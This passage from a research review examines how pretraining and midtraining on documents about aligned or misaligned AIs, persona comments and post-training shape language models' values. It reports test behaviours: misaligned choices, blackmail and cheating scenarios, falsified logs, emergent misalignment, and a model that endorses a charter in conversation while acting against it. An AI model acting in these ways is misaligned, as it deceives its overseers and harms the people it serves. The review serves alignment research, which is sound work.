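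| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Aligned examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and they worked on both sets of questions. Misaligned examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author, has written that adding aligned text worked so much better than filtering that the team did not make filtering a central recommendation.

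Adding text may have been so effective because the web has few documents about an AI deciding how to build its successor, and 2,800 new ones can easily outweigh them. But by that reasoning, the misaligned examples should have caused an equally large rise, and they didn't.

The effect of the examples seems to depend partly on when they appear in training. In further runs, the researchers left pretraining unchanged and added the examples only in midtraining, or only in a final stretch of 1 billion tokens after it. Both used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth of what the original runs used in pretraining alone. Misaligned examples raised the rate of misaligned choices on the matched questions to 67 per cent when added in midtraining and 74 per cent in the final stretch. On the textbook questions, the rates were 60 and 68 per cent. So the effect of misaligned text can extend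 to questions it was not written for, at least when the text comes late in training. Aligned examples also had a larger effect when they came late, cutting misaligned choices on the matched questions to 6 per cent in midtraining and 1 per cent in the final stretch.

Adding the aligned examples late is convenient for developers, because midtraining can start from an existing base model. It also reduced general ability less. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49 per cent on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 47 for the two models with late examples and 45 for the model with aligned examples throughout. Some individual drops were larger. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66 to 55 per cent with examples throughout. The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

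### What the questions can measure

The unfiltered model's 45 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected from a model that ignores the content of the options, and its choices were also the most influenced by the options' position among the base models. The figure therefore does not show a base model plotting against its developers nearly half the time. With misaligned examples, the rate rose to 51 per cent, which is about chance level. The low rates with aligned examples and the high rates with late misaligned ones are too far from 50 per cent to be explained this way.

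The match between documents and questions is a bigger concern. The researchers generated the documents from the same questions they later used as a test, so the model had already read thousands of accounts of an AI facing the dilemmas it was tested on. The textbook questions are only a partial check on this, since Claude wrote them too, in the same format and on the same themes. In a harder test, the researchers tried midtraining on public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and on stories about a virtuous character with a made-up name. Both did much worse than the targeted documents. This may be because stories devote many tokens to plot and scenery, but the researchers accept that similarity to the test may be the main cause of their large effect.

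The right answers are also easy to spot. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The researchers reasonably take this as proof that the questions measure obvious misalignment. But a single choice between two labelled options, one plainly good, shows what a model predicts an AI would pick, not what the model would do halfway through a long task with no options spelled out.

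The filtering result is harder to interpret than it appears from the table, because the blocklist caught far more than stories about rogue machines. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining documents. The team accepted many false alarms so that the blocklist would catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of hostile AIs and similar beings. It removed any page with a term such as "transformer" or "OpenAI", and any page that paired a word like "robot" with one from several lists of suspect words. One of those lists includes "goals", so the blocklist would probably remove a report on a robot football match. Technical terms such as "machine learning" triggered it most often. The filtered model therefore missed a good deal of writing about software, science and the military, and was trained on other pages more than once. It may have made fewer misaligned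 choices because it didn't see the stories about bad AIs, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of removing everything else.

The added documents also did not change the model's character very broadly. On a personality questionnaire, the base model with aligned examples scored lower than the unfiltered one on manipulativeness and psychopathy, but the two differed little on the five standard traits, such as openness and agreeableness.

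### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, modelled on Olmo 3's. It consisted of training on about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference training. The table shows the models' misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents. The last column gives the results with a system prompt (the developer's standing instruction) to be helpful, honest and harmless.

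| Training text | Base model | Assistant, no system prompt | Assistant, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned examples in the final stretch only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
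| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned examples in the final stretch only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

With the system prompt, the model given aligned examples throughout chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Pretraining text therefore made a difference that identical post-training did not remove. After post-training, midtraining alone gave about four fifths of the full benefit with the system prompt, but only about half without it.

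Some of the 25-point gap reflects a weak baseline. Geodesic also tested Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, finished assistants of about the same size trained without these synthetic documents. With the same system prompt, they scored 8 and 13 per cent. Those models had much more training, so they can't replace the controlled comparison, but their results show that ordinary development can reach similar scores on this test.

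The strangest result in the table is that the model given misaligned examples throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the unfiltered model. This held with and without the system prompt, and on the textbook questions. The researchers connect it with the finding that some toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to correct later. But adding the same kind of document only late had the opposite effect, leaving the assistant well above the baseline. If knowing more about misaligned AIs helps post-training, it is not obvious why learning about them late should hurt. The base model given misaligned examples throughout had also become much less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on them, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that either. Each condition was run only once, so I would not build a theory on this result.

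Each model's rates stayed roughly the same as they had been after post-training when it was further fine-tuned on Python problems and multiple-choice questions. None of the runs included reinforcement learning, which makes up much of the training of current assistants.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI tested that missing step in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. Its researchers started with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, that had completed standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Geodesic's aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), trained a second on the same number of misaligned ones, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety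 training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

On Geodesic's own questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned documents best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst. This replicates the original finding on a different model. However, the differences were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and all three models chose well much more often. The gaps narrowed again on the textbook questions.

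The order did not hold on evaluations that were less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven evaluations in chat, including tests of compliance with the company's published rules, tests of deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. On five of the seven, models trained on the aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly. Those trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while those trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being. On all seven, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the model with no extra midtraining.

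The agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task, included chances to break rules covertly and coding problems solvable only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs but worst on a test of verifying long documents, and these differences look like noise rather than a real effect. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. As it progressed, scores rose on every chat evaluation except blackmail, even though it rewarded only correct reasoning and code.

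In chat, models trained on stories about good AIs and models trained on stories about bad AIs mostly shifted in the same direction. They should have shifted in opposite directions if the content of the stories drove behaviour in general. OpenAI's researchers suggest that any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, regardless of how the stories end. They also wonder whether the documents simply made the models better at recognising when they were being tested.

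This is the best evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis, but it has limits. There may have been too little text to affect a larger model. The documents came in one block, with no ordinary text mixed in, and the experiment did not alter pretraining, so it doesn't show whether years of web text about AI, spread across an entire corpus, has effects that a short block of fiction doesn't.

### A persona from the start of pretraining

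In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) intervened from the beginning of training. They tried to write the assistant itself into the corpus instead of adding stories about other AIs. A language model read pretraining documents up to a random point and inserted a short first-person comment there, judging what it had read against a constitution, a written set of principles for the assistant. Each comment was preceded by a special marker for the assistant's turn, which later introduced the assistant's replies in post-training. The model trained on this text is meant to learn about the world from the documents and about the assistant's values from the comments.

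They annotated every document that a safety classifier rated harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text, for a total of about 10 per cent of documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens, so they added only about 0.55 per cent to the training text. The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers trained one version with the comments throughout pretraining and another with the same comments only in midtraining, and arranged the loss so that both versions learned from exactly the same tokens. This is a cleaner test of timing than Geodesic's, where the models that got examples throughout also got many more of them.

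The model trained with comments throughout did better on tests of values than the one with comments only in midtraining. It chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often on moral dilemmas that the training text had not targeted, such as whether an AI that finds faked results in a life-saving drug trial should report them or keep the drug available. It was also better at picking the answer that complied with the constitution, and it ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Comments in midtraining alone worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something harmful.

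This result can be reconciled with Geodesic's apparently contrary finding, that late examples are enough, if what matters is how closely the training text resembles the test. Geodesic's documents described the situations in its test questions, and late training can teach those. The persona comments were about ordinary web pages, so choosing well in the dilemmas required the model to extend a set of values to new cases. OpenAI's result is also consistent with this explanation, since its late training worked on the questions closest to the training data and had less effect on the rest. The three set-ups were quite different, however, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

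The wording of the comments also mattered. On the constitution test, third-person comments did little better than no comments in smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters. If that holds generally, it is a problem for the strongest version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis, because most writing about AI on the web is in the third person.

The advantage also depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues had the same language model rewrite the example conversations under the same constitution, so that the assistant's replies matched the comments from pretraining. When they used the original replies instead, the advantage on the dilemmas did not appear. They call the required link persona binding. To check that values carried over from pretraining, they removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. The assistant still cited the articles removed in this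 way 21 per cent as often as it normally would, while a model pretrained without the comments never cited them.

How far this will scale is uncertain. On the dilemmas, the advantage over midtraining was only about 4 points in the smaller models, so nearly all of the advantage appeared with one increase in model size. The researchers measured choices by the probability of each option because models this small often hedge or refuse. They have not yet tested whether the persona survives reinforcement learning.

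### Emergent misalignment and conflicting examples

Developers would most like this kind of training to protect a model from later failures. One known failure is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Geodesic fine-tuned its four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on aligned examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

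O'Brien, Young and colleagues have since tried a more specific remedy in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents explain that AIs may behave badly in this mode, for research purposes, and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine, and tested it without that prompt. On tests unrelated to the advice, its rate of misaligned behaviour was about 20 points lower than that of a model without this treatment.

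That is a good demonstration of out-of-context learning, since the new token had no meaning except what the documents gave it. It is less impressive as a safeguard, because the result did not hold up reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that merely resembled the quarantine prompt brought some of the bad behaviour back. Telling the model in plain words during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice was simpler and worked as well or better.

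Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later examples override what a model learned from earlier documents. They invented a shipping business in which an AI dispatcher picks a crew for each voyage, and wrote one set of documents in which dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules and another in which they maximise profit. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew, so the examples did not show which to follow. When the two later favoured different crews, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

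The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained model now followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. Rules that appeared in the documents but never in the examples also carried over weakly. In the larger model, midtraining raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent. The increase was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing an AI following them.

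The business is fictional, and Baines and colleagues note that frontier companies may do this kind of midtraining differently. Still, the results give reason to doubt checks that rely on asking a model about its values. In conversation, the charter-trained model whose choices had flipped still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that followed it. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew.

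## How much survives post-training

A base model and the assistant made from it can answer the same question about abortion very differently, and researchers disagree about what post-training changes. One view is that post-training sets an assistant's values, while the pretraining corpus supplies mainly language and knowledge. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view, concluding that supervised fine-tuning is the dominant influence on a model's final values, though the study deliberately leaves out pretraining. The rival view is that post-training hides the base model's tendencies without removing them. Tam argues this for party politics and calls the assistant's neutrality a mask. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour.

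If post-training sets a model's values, base models trained on different corpora should become alike after the same post-training, and later training on unrelated material should not bring the differences back. If post-training only hides the values learned in pretraining, the differences should still be detectable, for example in the models' activations or after further fine-tuning. Experiments on text about AI and on safety have had mixed results. Geodesic's models kept some effect of their pretraining documents through identical post-training, and their scores then stayed roughly steady through fine-tuning on Python problems. In Maini and colleagues' models, differences that safety training had hidden came back after fine-tuning on mathematics.

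### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

Tam compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta post-trained the Instruct version with supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best among several sampled answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Tam gave both versions 84 sentence openings about political issues, historical events, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. She scored each opening along the partisan direction her probe had found in congressional tweets. For the Instruct model, positive scores are on the Republican side.

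The Instruct model's scores spanned a range of 0.40 (−0.01 to 0.39), compared with 1.75 for the base model (−0.50 to 1.25). The base model had adopted the Heritage Foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model introduced it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The base model completed "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment", and the Instruct model listed events and controversies. Both models gave much the same advice on steak.

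A range depends only on its two most extreme cases, so the standard deviation is a better guide. It fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the Instruct model. But a few prompts, the openings about the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and abortion, account for about 44 per cent of the variance in the base model's scores. Without them, its standard deviation would be about 0.18, still two and a half times the Instruct model's.

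The main weakness is still that Tam fitted the direction on the Instruct model. Post-training changes which features are active at layer 18, so the base model's scores can't show a partisan lean. The scores themselves are another reason for caution. The base model's score for the Heritage Foundation is about 12 standard deviations above the average for Republican tweets, which was 0.08 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The Instruct model's average, 0.17, is also further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, although its answers are balanced. The narrower spread therefore shows that the Instruct model's activations vary less along this direction from prompt to prompt, not that its partisanship shrank by a factor of four. Some of the narrowing could come from the chat format, if the Instruct model received every opening inside the same fixed markers.

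Tam also split the activations into thousands of features. Across the 84 openings, 706 features were active in the base model and only 244 in the Instruct model. Five features with recognisable partisan content were occasionally active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. Pushing the activations along partisan features swayed the base model's text but left the Instruct model's balanced. She concludes that post-training cut the link between the partisan representation and the text. It may only have weakened the link, because in her earlier work, pushing along the whole partisan direction did make the Instruct model write partisan text.

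These results are good evidence that the Instruct model still represents the difference between the parties, but weaker evidence that it still prefers one. An assistant has to tell the two sides of a debate apart to summarise them, so some partisan structure would remain even in a model with no lean. Tam also tested only one model, and its developer may have aimed for neutrality more than others do.

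### Value rankings across Olmo 3's checkpoints

Olmo 3 allows a finer comparison because copies from each stage of its training are published. In July 2026, researchers released value rankings for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model at five stages: the base model, then the model after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Their test has 43,960 queries. Each one sets two values against each other without naming them, out of 265 values in all. A judge model compares the answer with 14 sample answers and rates it on both values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). The value with the higher rating wins, and a standard model for ranking competitors turns the wins into scores:

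P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A value whose score is one point higher than another's should win 73 per cent of the time.

The ranking changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO. It changed less during fine-tuning on reasoning and least during reinforcement learning, probably because reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could check. Instruction fine-tuning raised values associated with caution, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma, and DPO then lowered them.

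Refusals make these results hard to interpret. For many values, the top-rated sample answers are refusals. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by refusing to reproduce a text. If training makes a model refuse more often, all such values rise together, even if training hasn't changed the weight given to any of them. The researchers calculated how often the top-rated answers for each value were refusals and compared this with the rankings of 12 leading commercial models. The refusal-heavy values ranked high for Claude models and low for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

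The researchers then rewrote the test to avoid refusals, but the cautious values still tended to move together. Much of the apparent change in 265 values may therefore be a change in one general tendency. A base model mostly continues the text it is given, so it starts low on caution, and part of its jump in caution during fine-tuning comes from learning to decline.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran DPO on a sample of the preference data, then again on the same sample with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swapped version, which pushed towards caution, changed the ranking more. The model was already cautious from fine-tuning, so strengthening that tendency was easier than reversing it.

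### Stances during fine-tuning and preference training

Bhatia and colleagues measured stances instead of rankings. They put 550 questions on 11 topics to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points in post-training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. For each stance they then calculated

drift = average probability at the end of a stage − average probability at the start

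Supervised fine-tuning moved stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral share by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. Although neither dataset's makers set out to teach views on immigration, 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive, which explains the difference.

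Preference training on two popular datasets then had mostly small effects, though the researchers overstate this slightly when they say it changed little. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. The researchers attribute the mostly small effects to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO shifted the model's support for immigration by 0.53 if the preferred answers were supportive. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, still had almost no effect, because it penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

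This helps reconcile their results with those for Olmo 3, where DPO had a large effect. Preference training can change a value if the paired answers differ on it. The answers in Olmo 3's pairs probably differed in how readily they complied with requests, and the ranking test mostly detects that same difference.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in 2026 at a much larger scale. It gave pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no later stages. The resulting models behaved much like the finished products on tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that removing examples with undesirable traits from the fine-tuning data often works poorly, so a trait does not always come from the examples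 that display it.

Neither team varied the pretraining corpus, so although their results show that fine-tuning can outweigh later training stages, they don't show that it outweighs pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that the base Olmo 3 model shared its corpus's pattern of political stances before fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily further training removes an existing preference. They fine-tuned 11 copies of the base Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers. The share of answers matching the majority of Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the copies. They then trained each copy again on a new mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every copy to an even split when the new mixture was roughly even. DPO on an even mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and for some training sequences that included reinforcement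 learning, no mixture restored an even split. However, these preferences came from fine-tuning, and ones absorbed from trillions of tokens of pretraining data could be harder to remove.

### Reversal under further training

Ji and colleagues explain why such preferences might return by treating a language model as a compressor. The training loss, measured in bits, is the length of the text after a program compresses it using the model's predictions. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it saves the most space by prioritizing the largest dataset.

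Their theorem concerns a model that compresses a large pretraining corpus, a small post-training dataset and a still smaller new dataset together. As the new dataset grows, the model fits both older ones less well, and the damage is inversely proportional to their size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer one less:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD_KL(model ‖ Dᵢ)

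|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔD_KL is the change in how far the model's probabilities are from that dataset's. F is the same for both datasets. If the corpus is 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, the model's fit to the post-training data worsens 1,000 times as much.

The researchers looked for two effects. The first, resistance, means that a model is easier to train back towards its pretrained state than away from it. They saved three snapshots of each model during fine-tuning and had each one write answers. They then trained earlier snapshots on later ones' answers (forward) and later snapshots on earlier ones' answers (backward). Backward training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps ranged from substantial (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). A possible confound is that backward training always starts from the snapshot with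 more fine-tuning, which may be better at predicting answers of this kind.

Rebound means that a model reverts faster the further post-training has moved it. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive or safe examples lost that behaviour faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

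This is weaker evidence than it seems that models tend to revert to what they learned from the corpus. The second round of training pushed directly against the first, so the models did not revert on their own. If they were returning to a shared starting point, they should also have converged, but the models with more positive training ended up worse than the others.

The theorem treats all the data as one collection, but real models see data in sequence, and the latest data has an outsized influence. If the theorem's rule based on dataset size held literally, it would be hard to explain why Bhatia and colleagues' models changed their stances so early in fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and that they did not test the effect across the whole of pretraining and post-training.

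Later work suggests that factors other than size also affect the rebound. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the rebound is stronger when the new data covers a narrower range. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes that it is driven by examples whose target answers are furthest from what the post-trained model would say. If so, a developer could limit the rebound by choosing the fine-tuning data carefully. Ji and colleagues' experiments covered sentiment and safety, so it is unknown whether a model's political or religious leanings rebound in the same way.

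### Early data and inherited preferences

The timing of data may matter as much as its quantity. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on general web text, then on a specialist subject such as music, then on another, such as chemistry. For some models, the first stage also included part of the music text. After the second stage, all the models predicted music text about equally well. After the chemistry training, the models trained on music early had lost less of this ability.

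Part of the advantage could come from seeing more music text in total, so another experiment fixed the total and varied only the timing. Saving all the music text for the second stage gave the best initial results, but models that saw some of it early retained more after the chemistry training.

The proposed explanation uses a simplified two-layer network. Early exposure lets the network build features that only the specialist subject uses, and later training on other subjects leaves those features alone. Without early exposure, the network adapts features that it shares with other subjects, and later training overwrites them. These experiments measured how well models predict text, a capability rather than a value. If values behave the same way, a moral outlook that runs through the pretraining corpus would outlast one that appears only in post-training.

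*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* provides more direct evidence about values. The study had ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models favored words about love and relationships. The probabilities that the underlying base models gave these words differed in the same way.

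The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. With a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. These results fit the view that pretraining leaves lasting preferences, but the base models also differ in design and size, so their pretraining data may not explain the whole gap. The tests also used one-word answers, which are very different from advice to a user.

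### What moves and what stays

A formula for preference training and reinforcement learning shows how both views can be partly right. Many methods reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × e^(β × reward)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use this formula to explain how a slight majority among the people who rate answers can become a near-total preference in the model.

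If two models agree with a proposition 58 and 82 per cent of the time before post-training, and the reward for disagreeing is one point higher than for agreeing, they will agree 34 and 63 per cent of the time afterwards with β at 1. With β at 5, they will agree 1 and 3 per cent of the time, and will look almost identical on a test that counts answers. But the odds that the second model agrees will still be 3.3 times the first model's, as they were before post-training. If both answers earn the same reward, the original percentages will not change.

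Post-training is therefore most likely to change the values that its data addresses directly, such as willingness to refuse, neutrality on well-known controversies and stances that the example answers happen to share. Preferences that the data rarely touches, such as valuing freedom over love, are more likely to stay. However, the formula applies only to changes from the starting model, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. That earlier stage has no such penalty by default and can overwrite more.

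Post-training can also damage a model's abilities rather than just mask them. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, such as individual choice versus duty to the group. The chosen side soon dominated the models' default answers. With more training, the models also became worse at arguing the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Training them only to recognise the two sides restored much of the lost ability and left most of the new default in place. A model's default answers and its ability to recognise each side can therefore change separately, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

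Liu and colleagues found that a model's earlier training can affect how easily its answers change, even when that training is not apparent from its final answers. They compared models that leaned Republican after both rounds of training with models that were neutral after the first round and leaned Republican only after the second. They tried five ways of changing the models' answers, including prompts and further changes to the weights. All five changed more answers in the models that had been neutral. The most effective changed 36 per cent of answers in those models, compared with 20 per cent in the consistently Republican ones. Some of that gap may arise because the consistently Republican models leaned more strongly to begin with.
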